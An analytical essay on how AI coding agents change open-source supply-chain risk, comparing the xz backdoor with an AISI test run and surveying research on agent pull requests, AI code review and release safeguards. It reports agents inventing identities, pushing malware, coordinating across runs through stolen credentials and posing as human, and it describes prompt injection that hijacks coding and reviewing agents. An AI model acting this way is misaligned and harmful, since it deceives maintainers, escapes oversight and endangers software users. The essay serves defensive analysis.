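These experiments matter most to people who run agents and want them to stay within their task. An attacker could tell an agent to attack an open-source project and wouldn't need the model to misunderstand anything, but would need a model that didn't refuse. AISI had removed filters that ordinary customers can't switch off, so the incident is better evidence of what a model can do than of what an attacker could get a public model to do.

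### Compared with Jia Tan

The agent used several of the xz attacker's methods in a tiny fraction of the time.

| | xz (2021–2024) | Mythos 5 run (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Almost 28 months before the backdoor went in | Less than 34.5 hours |
| Identities | Jia Tan, several probable sockpuppets | Two GitHub accounts in the discussion, plus invented senders of messages |
| Useful work | More than 500 patches across several projects | One bug fix |
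| What the attacker wanted from the maintainer | A lasting role in the project | Approval of one change |
| Outcome | Two infected releases, live for 33 days | The maintainer refused the change |

The July run shows that an agent can invent people, write plausible messages for them and keep arguing after someone exposes it, all without a person directing each step. It can also write a working fix. These were parts of the xz attack too, but false supporters took little of the attacker's effort. Most of it went into work that made Jia Tan useful to Collin.

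An agent could probably do much of that work too, especially the documentation and translations. But the July run doesn't show whether an agent could sustain it for 14 months without arousing suspicion. Jia Tan had to help Collin privately, disagree with him about details and remain recognisably the same person throughout.

The July agent made no attempt to build a reputation. Its accounts were new, and its first known contribution to myNetwork contained malware. Gooding lists a contributor's history among the signals an agent could generate, which may be true, but this agent had none. In February 2026, hackerbot-claw didn't try to earn anyone's trust either.

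This haste doesn't prove that agents lack patience, because the July agent was trying to finish a task within one run and had nothing to gain from being helpful for a year first. Someone planning a long operation could instruct an agent differently, perhaps to send only honest patches until a person told it otherwise. A safety filter that checked only the patches could not then recognise the agent's first year of work as harmful.

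A long operation would also have to outlast any single run. Other agents in AISI's tests nearly solved this problem by accident. One left the credentials for its GitHub account publicly accessible, and agents in separate runs found them and took over the account. They left instructions for one another in a shared repository. An attacker could set up something similar on purpose, with notes on past conversations so that each new run continued in the same character. But the agents did this for days at most, and GitHub suspended the account. One of them appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

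### Waiting in many places at once

An agent can reduce the hours an attacker works without making a maintainer trust the contributor any sooner. A faster contributor than Jia Tan might have been less welcome, since every patch gave the maintainer, Lasse Collin, more to review. An agent that submitted 500 patches in a month would look strange and would probably exhaust his patience.

Agents would save an attacker time by building trust in many projects at once. Jia Tan contributed to several projects, but one person can keep up only so many friendly correspondences. With agents, an attacker could start a hundred and drop those where the maintainer stayed cautious. An attacker with less specific aims than the xz attacker could use whichever project granted write access first.

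A larger operation would be easier to expose in one respect, because investigators can link accounts that have similar writing styles or that one operator controls from the same machines. A mistake in one project could lead investigators to the other ninety-nine.

An attacker may not even need patience. One friendly email was enough for the event-stream attacker, and an agent can easily write one. Only one active person had write access to each of 156 dormant repositories in *Weekend at Bernie's*. If one such person in 200 would hand over control to a polite stranger, an attacker who wrote to all 156 would have about a 54% chance of at least one acceptance. The one-in-200 rate is invented, but the example shows why the effort per attempt matters. A person might not think it worthwhile to study 156 neglected projects and write a suitable offer to each, but an agent could do it in an afternoon.

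Some attacks don't require a maintainer's trust. Gooding describes a separate test in which Mythos 5 published its own malicious package on PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems and stole credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it. That agent did more damage than the one that tried to persuade people, which fits the older pattern of attackers mostly publishing their own packages. An attacker who wants to infect a few machines quickly has little reason to spend a year earning a maintainer's trust. That effort is worthwhile mainly for reaching the users of one particular project.

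### What a project can ask of a newcomer

Checks on new accounts are the first obstacle, and they stopped some attacks in AISI's simulations. When Mythos 5 didn't deliver malicious code, the main reasons given in its reasoning were practical. In one example, it had failed to get a working email address or GitHub account. In the real incident, the agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks after an initial failure. Such checks are even weaker against a human attacker, who can register the accounts by hand and then have an agent use them.

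A project could instead require an existing contributor to vouch for anyone new. That would have made the July agent's second account useless, because an account that nobody knows can't vouch for another. But Collin knew Jia Tan only through the work and the messages, and would surely have vouched for him on that basis. Agents that send good patches for months could get vouched for in the same way.

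Debian's rule that a prospective developer must meet a maintainer in person is much harder for an agent to satisfy. An attacker could send a human accomplice, but each false identity would need a person to appear for it, which would remove most of the advantage of running a hundred at once. The rule also excludes honest people who live far from any maintainer or have good reasons to stay anonymous. It would be excessive for a small library whose author has never met any of its users.

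Closing a project to pull requests from outsiders would have stopped the July attempt at the first step. It would also turn away the programmer who fixes the leap-year bug, and it wouldn't prevent a stranger from emailing the maintainer to offer help, as right9ctrl did. Maintainers with as little time as Tarr and Collin had may have to choose between accepting help from someone they can't vet and continuing alone.

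## Is a malicious change harder to catch when an agent wrote it?

A hijacked agent already has a role in the project, so the attacker can skip the months of helpful patches used to earn trust. The harmful code still has to look ordinary to anyone who reads it before the merge. How much an agent helps with this depends on how well it hides the code and how carefully people and AI reviewers read its work.

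### Hiding code inside a requested fix

Disguising the earlier attacks took expertise, whether in kernel bugs or in how Copay built its wallet. A coding agent can supply much of that expertise to an attacker who knows little about the project. It can read all the code, and someone has usually just asked it to fix something, so it can put the harmful lines inside a working fix written in the project's usual style.

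In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code plan and write attacks on ten real projects, mostly web software in Python. One session looked for a security protection worth breaking, another wrote the malicious change and a program that exploited it, and a third divided the change into parts that each looked reasonable. The researchers kept only the 208 attacks for which the exploit worked, the project's tests still passed and two people agreed that the result was plausible. One weakened a "trust this browser" feature so that a stolen cookie, the small file that identifies a trusted browser, stayed valid after the victim reset their password.

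An attacker who hides a few sentences in a bug report has much less control than Wang and colleagues, who could give direct orders, test the result and try again. The agent decides where the harmful code goes and how to write it, and it may write it badly, leave part of it out or mention it in the pull request description. The attacker can practise on a copy of the agent, but the real one may still write something different, because language models don't give the same answer every time.

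The instruction may also remain in the project's discussion, as most of those in Nakibly and Babo's census did, and a suspicious reviewer can compare it with the code. The kernel maintainers who received the hypocrite commits had no such text to look for. But few reviewers have a reason to search an issue's raw text for hidden comments, and the attacker can edit the issue afterwards, as in the Cline case. Leftover text is therefore more likely to help investigators after an attack than reviewers deciding whether to merge.

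### How closely people read agents' work

Agents started 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. By these figures, the total more than doubled in six months, so reviewers also had more human-written pull requests to read. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports that developers uploaded code to the site 17.9 billion times this year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

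Agents' changes also tend to be bigger, at least in one kind of code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure files, which specify the machines, networks and permissions that a cloud provider should set up. Agents' pull requests were about four times as large as people's. This could help an attacker, because one harmful line is easier to miss among several hundred others than in a short patch. A stranger's patch has to be short, as Wu and Lu assumed, but maintainers who use an agent may expect large changes from it.

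Barrak and colleagues distinguished openly labelled agents from "silent" ones, where a developer opens the pull request and only traces in the commits, such as a co-author line, reveal the agent. Projects merged 87.4% of the silent agents' pull requests and 78.9% of people's, but within the same repository they merged the silent agents' 4.0 percentage points less often than people's. The silent agents' overall rate is probably higher because developers use agents more in projects that merge almost everything. Projects merged openly labelled agents' pull requests 8.4 points less often than people's for the same type of change in the same repository. The label may make reviewers more cautious, or labelled agents may do worse work because nobody checks it before they submit it.

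#### Speed and comments

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merge agents' pull requests several times faster than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster average merges for all five agents it covered, with OpenAI's Codex the fastest. It suggests that agents may get narrower tasks, which take less time to review.

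The two studies had different results on how much discussion agents' work receives. In one, four of the five agents received more comments on average than people did. In the other, Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' work, both in total and per line changed. The difference may come from how each study counted comments by machines. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), AI systems had written 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests, and about a quarter of the comments people wrote were commands to steer an agent.

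Many agents' pull requests show no sign of a human reviewer. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study by Duma and colleagues that put the share at 61.4%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests from agents and found no sign in 79.1% of them that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. A person had visibly intervened in one of the 167 from Codex. But a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything, so these figures probably overstate how much code went unread.

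#### Who presses the merge button

Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for people's pull requests. However, in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for people's pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

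The account that opens the pull request also matters. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests intended to make programs faster. Somebody other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Projects merged about 95% of the approved pull requests from each group. Without approval, they merged only 12% of the agents' pull requests but 61% of the people's, usually because the author did the merging.

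In the crewAI project, for example, an agent's proposal to delete two lines stalled for lack of approval. Four weeks later a developer proposed the same deletion. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it 14 minutes after opening it. In the airbyte project, agents' work also got more scrutiny than people's. Other people approved 72 of the 169 pull requests from agents but only 17 of the 162 from people, who mostly merged their own.

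An attacker would therefore do better to hijack an agent on a developer's computer than one with its own account. The developer may merge the change without waiting for anyone, and colleagues may not know that an agent wrote it.

#### Do reviewers get used to agents?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in 2025. Their overall approval rate for these pull requests rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

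Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But they did not measure code quality, and companies updated their agents during the year. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. Growing workloads may also have contributed, since the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same rise in approval, but it uses the same collection of pull requests and so adds little independent support.

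Agarwal and colleagues point out that this trend is the opposite of theirs, but the two findings are compatible. Yu's data end in July 2025, about when the share of unreviewed merges began to fall. A project can also have a reviewer for every change while each reviewer looks less closely.

None of these studies tested whether reviewers catch malicious code. Researchers recorded whether someone looked at a change and whether the project accepted it, and nearly all the changes were presumably honest. A fast merge may mean a careless reviewer or a simple fix. The figures do show that many agents' changes reach a project without a second person's approval. Reviewers also miss flaws in code they do read, as Wu and Lu's catch rates for honest mistakes in the kernel showed.

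### AI reviewers and planted flaws

Many projects now use AI tools to review pull requests. Wang and colleagues tested three of these tools, with various models, on their 208 attacks. They presented each attack in four ways and counted it as detected only if the tool's report identified the actual harm. The table shows the percentage detected.

| How the attack arrived | OpenCodeReview with DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCodeReview with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Copilot with GPT-5.4 mini | Copilot with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
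|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one pull request | 42% | 56% | 67% | 79% | 64% | 61% |
| Split across several | 47% | 60% | 71% | 79% | 65% | 62% |
| Split, with 16 genuine changes in between | 34% | 55% | 65% | 66% | 59% | 56% |
| Each part combined with genuine work | 29% | 46% | 58% | 69% | 54% | 51% |

Splitting an attack into several pull requests did not help the attacker, probably because the tool had several chances to detect it. Combining the harmful parts with genuine work helped. In those tests, each pull request contained real code from the project's history and a description that plausibly explained the whole change. A hijacked agent would produce much the same thing if it added a harmful line to the fix its user wanted and described the whole change as that fix.

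Tools detected far fewer attacks when they reviewed a batch of changes at once. With 24 genuine changes in the batch, the three tools running Claude Haiku 4.5 found 16% to 22% of the attacks, compared with 50% to 60% when they reviewed the same changes one at a time. A project that checks everything together just before a release might miss attacks that it would have caught earlier.

Some failures were errors of judgement. In the "trust this browser" attack, a tool correctly described both harmful edits but treated them as a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience, so it did not flag them.

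Wang and colleagues ran each test once and didn't report how often the tools flagged harmless changes. They also mostly used small or older models, so the best current models may do better.

#### False alarms and reassuring words

A reviewer could catch every attack by objecting to every change, and some models come close to doing that. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed such vulnerabilities. With neutral instructions, five of the models flagged more than 95% of the vulnerable files, but also 88% to 97% of the fixed ones. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, flagged 68.4% of both, so its verdicts did not help distinguish vulnerable files from fixed ones.

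Some of the fixed files may have contained other real flaws. But even when the models correctly flagged a vulnerable file, they often gave the wrong reason, from 46% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A maintainer who received warnings like these about nearly every file would soon stop reading them. Lily, the backdoor detector, raised far fewer false alarms in its own tests.

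The researchers then told the models that the files did not contain the type of vulnerability in question. GPT-4o mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.5's fell the least, from 95.7% to 88.8%. In a separate test with two real review tools, hiding the pull request's description restored detection in every case where a misleading description had prevented it. But a reviewer without the description can't check whether the code does what its author intended.

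*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested reassuring descriptions on changes to real code. The researchers took 150 security fixes from the history of open-source projects and reversed each one to bring back the old vulnerability. They then wrote 15 misleading descriptions for each change, claiming, for instance, that it merely tidied the code or that colleagues had already approved it. Of the resulting 2,250 pull requests, they discarded 1,188 as too easy because two small models had both rejected them.

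The remaining 1,062 went to eight AI reviewers, whose instructions didn't mention security. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored more than 80% on flaws that let an attacker insert database commands or program code. On use-after-free bugs, the type that Wu and Lu tried to plant, they scored only 30% and 20%. These scores count only rejections that cited the vulnerability, but a reviewer can also block a harmful change for another reason, as Dan Carpenter may have done with one of the kernel patches. The scores also come from the harder half of the attacks, so they are not typical detection rates.

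Claims of prior approval got past the two small models most often, while claims that a change only tidied the code mostly failed. A maintainer can easily check whether colleagues approved a change, but an AI reviewer that sees only the pull request may be unable to.

#### Flaws that people had missed

AI review has also found flaws in code that had already been through a project's ordinary process. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes PRGuard, a tool designed to block a pull request only when it can point to the specific vulnerability and the code that proves it. The researchers ran it on old pull requests from production software and confirmed twelve undisclosed vulnerabilities across five repositories by writing a program that exploited each one. The flaws were probably honest mistakes, but a reviewer that can find a subtle mistake has some chance of finding a deliberate flaw that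 looks the same.

AI reviewers have stopped deliberate attacks too, as ambient-code's did when hackerbot-claw tried to hijack it.

An attacker can target the reviewer as well as the code. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that got a reviewing agent to accept a change it had not really examined. The GitInject tests also showed that an outsider's pull request can contain instructions for the agent that reads it. If a project's coding agent and reviewing agent both read the same poisoned issue, the attacker may be able to hijack both.

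Projects don't seem to treat an AI review as equal to a human one. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) judged much of the AI feedback to be noise and found that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The lower merge rate doesn't mean that AI reviewers blocked more bad code, because pull requests that no maintainer cares about may get only an AI review.

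### Who may approve an agent's change

When a developer asks Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, for a change in a repository that requires approvals, that developer's approval doesn't count and somebody else must give one, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This stops one developer from using the agent to get around a rule that two people must see every change.

The rule makes most sense if the requester might be the attacker. When an outsider has hijacked the agent, the requester is honest and knows what the change was supposed to do, so they may be the most likely person to notice an extra line. But they may also be in a hurry and inclined to assume that the agent did as asked. A second reviewer helps against both kinds of attack.

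The rule has no effect in a project that doesn't require approvals, and a maintainer working alone has nobody to ask for approval. It also covers only pull requests that GitHub recognises as Copilot's. If an agent on a developer's computer commits under the developer's name, GitHub treats the change as the developer's own work.

As a separate safeguard, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor by default, so CI doesn't run on its changes until a person approves. But in March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators remove this step to get test results sooner (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*).

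AI reviewers have also gained authority. By default, Copilot's review is only a comment, and GitHub doesn't count it towards the required approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let it count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). They can limit this to certain files, and an approval lapses if anyone adds new commits. In a project that turns this on and requires only one approval, an AI system's approval could satisfy the rule for a change written by another AI system. Someone might still have to press the merge button, but the rule would no longer guarantee that a second person had read the code.

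The Linux kernel's documentation on coding assistants makes the person who submits a patch responsible for any AI-generated code in it. That person must review the code and add their own "Signed-off-by" line, which an agent may not add. The line doesn't prove that anybody read the code, and the PHP attacker forged one. The independent check comes from the maintainer who decides whether to accept the patch, as it did before anyone used agents.

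### Do agents overwhelm reviewers or give small projects one?

The main reason to expect malicious changes by agents to be harder to catch is that reviewers have limited time. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* acknowledges that the rapid growth in contributions has strained several communities, and describes a new cap on how many pull requests some contributors can have open at once. Agents can produce code faster than people can read it. Even if most of the excess comes from strangers, it takes up hours that a maintainer could have spent reviewing changes by the project's own agent. The second review of the University of Minnesota's kernel patches showed how much careful reading matters.

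The optimistic argument is strongest for the many projects with one maintainer, whose work nobody reviews now. Copilot usually finishes a review in under 30 seconds. Even a tool that misses 40% of attacks would be better than no reviewer, provided the maintainer doesn't start relying on it instead of reading the code.

That condition may be hard to meet. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that 53% of reviewed pull requests from people were reviewed only by AI. Without the AI system, some of those changes might have had no review, and others might have been reviewed by a person who instead left it to the AI. The figure doesn't separate these two cases.

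An AI reviewer would have done little to stop the event-stream and xz attacks, because crucial parts of both were never in a repository. It might have noticed the stray dot in xz's Landlock check, but Jia Tan could have ignored the warning or explained it away. An AI reviewer would be more useful against a hijacked agent, because the agent may not be able to dismiss the reviewer's objections and its user wouldn't want to.

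Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review and concluded that the effect of AI depends on the expertise of a project's people and how they organise the work. This conclusion rests on opinions rather than measurements, but it fits the evidence from planted flaws. An AI reviewer adds protection when it checks small changes one at a time and a person who understands the code still decides whether to accept them. It adds much less when its approval replaces that person's, because an attacker then only has to mislead the software.

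## What still stands between a malicious commit and the people who run the code?

Suppose the maintainer of the date library merges the leap-year fix into the main branch with an attacker's extra line in it. People who use the calendar application are still running the old version of the library, so the line can't affect them until someone publishes a new version and it reaches their machines.

An attacker who only wants secrets may not need anyone to merge the malicious commit. *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories* (Singh, 2026) describes an attack through two automated accounts, not necessarily AI agents, at HashiCorp, which makes software for managing cloud servers. The accounts pushed CI workflows and test files that steal secrets, and nobody merged any of them. CI can run code from an unmerged branch, so a project that stores its publishing credentials in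 CI may lose them before anyone reviews the change.

### A separate decision to publish

Some projects publish automatically. npm's *Trusted publishers*, a guide for projects that release from CI, includes a sample workflow that publishes a package whenever someone pushes a version tag, and nobody has to look at the finished package first.

npm's staging queue, available since May 2026, adds a maintainer's approval. The CI job can put a package in the queue, but its own credentials can't give that approval. The maintainer can download the package and inspect it first, but can also approve it unread. npm's *Staged publishing* describes a feature, still rolling out, for approving up to 100 packages with a single two-factor check. A maintainer who took the attacker's line for part of the leap-year fix would probably approve the package too.

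According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), new configurations for publishing from CI stage releases by default, and maintainers must switch on direct publishing. Configurations created before 20 May 2026 still publish directly unless someone changes them.

A queue like this would not have stopped the event-stream or xz attacks, because right9ctrl and Jia Tan published releases themselves, and npm requires a maintainer's approval but not a second person's. PHP already separated committing from publishing, which is why its backdoor never reached a release.

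### Credentials that only the release job can use

Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Two factor authentication across package registries* that a CI job can't tap a security key. Projects that published from CI therefore stored long-lived tokens that skipped the two-factor check, and anyone who stole one could publish from another computer. Cline's stolen token still worked weeks after the attacker opened the malicious issue.

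Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. When the workflow the maintainer authorised runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying it. npm checks the statement against the maintainer's settings and gives the job a short-lived credential.

npm is also restricting the old tokens. Those that skip the two-factor check can no longer add maintainers or change who may publish a package (GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026)). From around January 2027 they will only be able to put packages in the staging queue, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Under that rule, the token that Cline failed to cancel would not have been enough to release version 2.3.0.

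None of this helps if the attacker can change the release workflow. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack on the npm package dforge-mcp on 9 September 2026. The attacker had gained control of a maintainer's account that could push to the main branch. They changed three lines so that every push started the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. The first malicious version was broken. The second contained a program that fetched more malicious code, and it was the newest version for just under 36 minutes. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, concluded that anyone who could push to the repository could also publish the package.

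A hijacked agent with permission to edit workflows could do the same. A configuration that allowed only staging would have kept the package in the queue, unless the attacker could also log in to npm as a maintainer. npm suggests requiring approval before a release job runs and limiting who may create version tags. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release.

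Trusted publishing has also had faults. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one involving slugs, the short names that identify projects in web addresses.

### Records of where a package came from

When a project uses trusted publishing from a public repository on GitHub or GitLab, npm also attaches a provenance attestation, a signed record of the repository, commit and workflow that produced the package. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) distinguishes this record from a registry's ordinary signature, which shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone uploaded it. A package uploaded with a stolen token gets the same kind of registry signature as a genuine one.

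SLSA's *Build*, part of a published set of graded security requirements for software, defines three levels of protection. Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the record, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires protection against tampering during the build.

Such records would have made the event-stream and xz attacks harder to hide. Both relied on code that was in the published package but not in the repository. If users had accepted only packages that a hosted service had built from the repository, the attackers would have had to put that code in the public source. Both had commit access and could have done so, but other people would have had a chance to read it. npm still accepts packages without such a record, so an attacker can leave it out and hope that nobody checks.

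A build record gives no protection against malicious code in the commit itself. The harmful dforge-mcp release had a valid record that correctly named the attacker's commit. CloudSEK wrote, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." In June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to push commits unconnected to the projects' existing history, which avoided code review. According to Unit 42, the attacker then published at least 32 compromised packages, all with accurate build records.

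SLSA has therefore added requirements for source code. Level 1 of SLSA's *Source* requires a version control system such as git. Level 2 requires an intact history and a reliable record of who changed what, and level 3 requires the hosting site to enforce the project's own rules continuously. At level 4, two trusted people must approve the final version of every change to a protected branch. The requirements also forbid moving or deleting version tags, which would have blocked the method used against tj-actions in 2025.

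Level 4 would have stopped the PHP commits before they entered the repository. Event-stream had only one active maintainer, so it could not have reached that level. In xz, Collin would have had to approve Jia Tan's new test files, but he had little reason to refuse, because the folder already contained many similar files.

SLSA counts only humans as trusted people, so an AI reviewer's approval doesn't satisfy level 4. But a project may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review if no single person can influence its identity or code. SLSA gives Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, as an example. A coding agent that reads strangers' bug reports is a poor candidate, because a stranger can change what it does without touching its code. A project that took the definition literally might exempt such an agent anyway.

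### Rebuilding the package

Users don't have to trust a build record if they can repeat the build and compare the result with the published file, as Solarin and colleagues did. This works best when the build is reproducible, meaning the same source and tools always produce an identical file.

Rebuilding flatmap-stream 0.1.1 from GitHub would have exposed the extra code and the file of supposed test data if someone had taken the mismatch with the npm package seriously. But harmless mismatches are so common on npm that it is hard to expect anyone to do so.

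Whether a check would have caught the xz backdoor depends on what counts as the source. Comparing the release with the repository would have revealed the altered build script. But a distribution that rebuilt its package from the release would have run the same script and produced a matching copy of the backdoored library.

Rebuilding the package from source would not have helped in the PHP case, and it would not help against any hijacked agent that commits its harmful code openly. The attack is in the source as well as the package, so the two match.

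### Plugin4Shell: a check that nobody performed

Users can also protect themselves by pinning a dependency to one exact version. A commit's hash, a string of 40 characters calculated from its contents and history, identifies only that commit. Marketplaces for coding-agent plugins pin each plugin to the hash of a reviewed commit, so the agent installs the reviewed code even if the plugin's owner later changes the project.

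In September 2026, researchers at Air Security showed that four agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the pinned commit without checking that they had received it. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell*, Git allows a branch name to look exactly like a commit hash and uses the branch if both exist. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could name a branch after the reviewed commit's hash, put malicious code in it and make it the default. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the pinned commit. Gemini CLI instead downloaded the right commit, then switched to the attacker's code if the default branch was called FETCH_HEAD.

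The attack worked without the victim clicking anything. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, marketplaces could not fix the problem, so users had to update their agents. The fix was a one-line check that compares the installed commit with the pinned one and stops if they differ. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, Microsoft had not, and Google did not plan to because it was retiring Gemini CLI.

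The attack requires control of the plugin's repository, which an attacker could get by offering to help a tired maintainer, as right9ctrl did. The marketplace's earlier review would not protect users in that case. A hijacked agent that can only commit code would normally lack the administrator permission needed to change the default branch.

### Waiting before installing

A newly published version is most dangerous before anyone has examined it, so some tools now wait before installing or proposing it. Since April 2026, the package manager pnpm has ignored versions less than 24 hours old by default, according to the technical blogger Robert. npm has offered a similar delay since February but leaves it off by default. Yarn and Bun also have one, according to Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration*. Dependabot now waits three days before proposing an update,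 according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026).

Waiting a day before installing new releases would have protected users from the malicious dforge-mcp release and from Cline 2.3.0, which was available for about eight hours. It would have done almost nothing against event-stream or xz, whose harmful versions were available for weeks before anyone recognised them.

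A longer wait might not help, because users found both of those attacks by running the software. If everyone had waited two months, the discoveries might have come two months later. Waiting works best when someone can detect the attack without being a victim, as StepSecurity's monitoring system did with Cline. Waiting also delays security fixes, which leaves users exposed to flaws that attackers already know about.

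npm now does some checking before anyone can install a package. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) describes an automatic scan that usually takes about five minutes and can block a release or hold it for a person to review. Whether it would have recognised the encrypted code in flatmap-stream is doubtful, given that Arvanitis and colleagues thought common analysis tools would have missed it.

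Other rules block particular kinds of attack. Since July 2026, npm has by default stopped dependencies from running their own scripts during installation. That would not have prevented the dforge-mcp attack, whose code ran when the user started the program, or the event-stream attack, whose code ran when another program loaded the package. PyPI now freezes releases after 14 days. *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) presents this as a defence against attackers who quietly add a malicious file to an old version. Such a rule would not have stopped the event-stream attacker, who published a new version.

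npm also blocks changes from important accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. One critic quoted by InfoQ said he had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, which would have let him reset the password and send code to roughly 70,000 companies. An author who has abandoned an email address is unlikely to notice a problem within three days.

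### Staged testing by Linux distributions

Linux distributions release new software first to people who have chosen to run an unfinished system, such as Debian unstable or Fedora Rawhide, and it reaches ordinary servers only after months of use and testing. Far fewer people can publish to these distributions than to npm, because Debian and Fedora accept source code only from a vetted group of packagers, whereas npm accepts finished packages from anyone with an account.

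This stopped the xz backdoor from reaching most servers. The attacker had passed every earlier barrier, and Debian's build machines had compiled it, but the first people to receive it were developers and testers such as Freund. The attacker evidently understood this obstacle, because they had pressed distributions to adopt the new version quickly.

In the same debate over npm's rules, another commenter argued that distributions are safer because fewer people can publish and updates arrive later, and that these matter more than signatures. The xz case supports this view, since the malicious release had a valid signature that protected nobody, and most users were safe because the update had not reached them yet.

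Copay had no comparable stage for its dependencies. BitPay built the wallet with whatever version of flatmap-stream npm supplied and shipped it to customers.

Staged testing is less likely to catch a flaw that causes no symptoms. CVE-2019-12819, the accidental kernel bug that Wu and Lu used as their model, remained in released kernels for years. A deliberate bug of the same kind would probably have passed a distribution's testing too.

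### The same protections against a hijacked agent

How much these protections help depends on whether the agent can reach anything that controls a release.

| Protection | Agent that can commit but has no route to a release | Agent that can reach release credentials or workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before publishing | The maintainer may approve the harmful code unknowingly | Stops an unexpected release if the maintainer refuses it |
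| Trusted publishing | The attacker has to wait for an ordinary release | No lasting token to steal, but a hijacked workflow may publish directly |
| Build record | Correctly names the malicious commit | Correct if the workflow built the package; possibly missing if the attacker used a stolen token |
| Rebuilding | The package matches the source | Exposes code that is only in the package |
| Waiting and staged testing | Help if someone notices in time | Help if someone notices in time |

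A hijacked agent that cannot publish a release can still get malicious code to users if its change is merged, because the maintainer unknowingly builds the next version from the main branch, approves it and publishes it under their own name. After the merge, the best chance of stopping the change is for someone to read the code before the release. PHP's release schedule left about eight months for that, but a small library that publishes after every merge may leave only minutes.

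Agents with a route to a release are easier to stop, because they have to do something unusual. A maintainer who finds an unexpected package in the staging queue has an obvious reason to reject it. According to InfoQ, GitHub has also made its shared cache read-only for jobs that untrusted people can start. The Cline attacker had relied on poisoning that cache, as had Worty and Madder.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers demonstrated attacks on coding agents in the GitHub repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all build such agents. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that the researchers stole credentials and kept control of agents by altering workflow files. Projects that copied the companies' default settings could have had the same weaknesses.

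### Removal, tracing and repair

Once someone identifies a malicious release, the registry can withdraw it within minutes, but withdrawal doesn't remove the copies people have already installed and may not warn those people. When CloudSEK published its report, 11 days after the dforge-mcp attack, neither the maintainer nor the two main vulnerability databases it checked had issued an advisory. Old copies can also stay in circulation, as the xz backdoor did in Docker images.

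Maintainers usually repair the source code with a new commit that undoes the bad one. Erasing the bad commit from git's history would change the hash of every later commit and break the references of anyone who had pinned one of those hashes.

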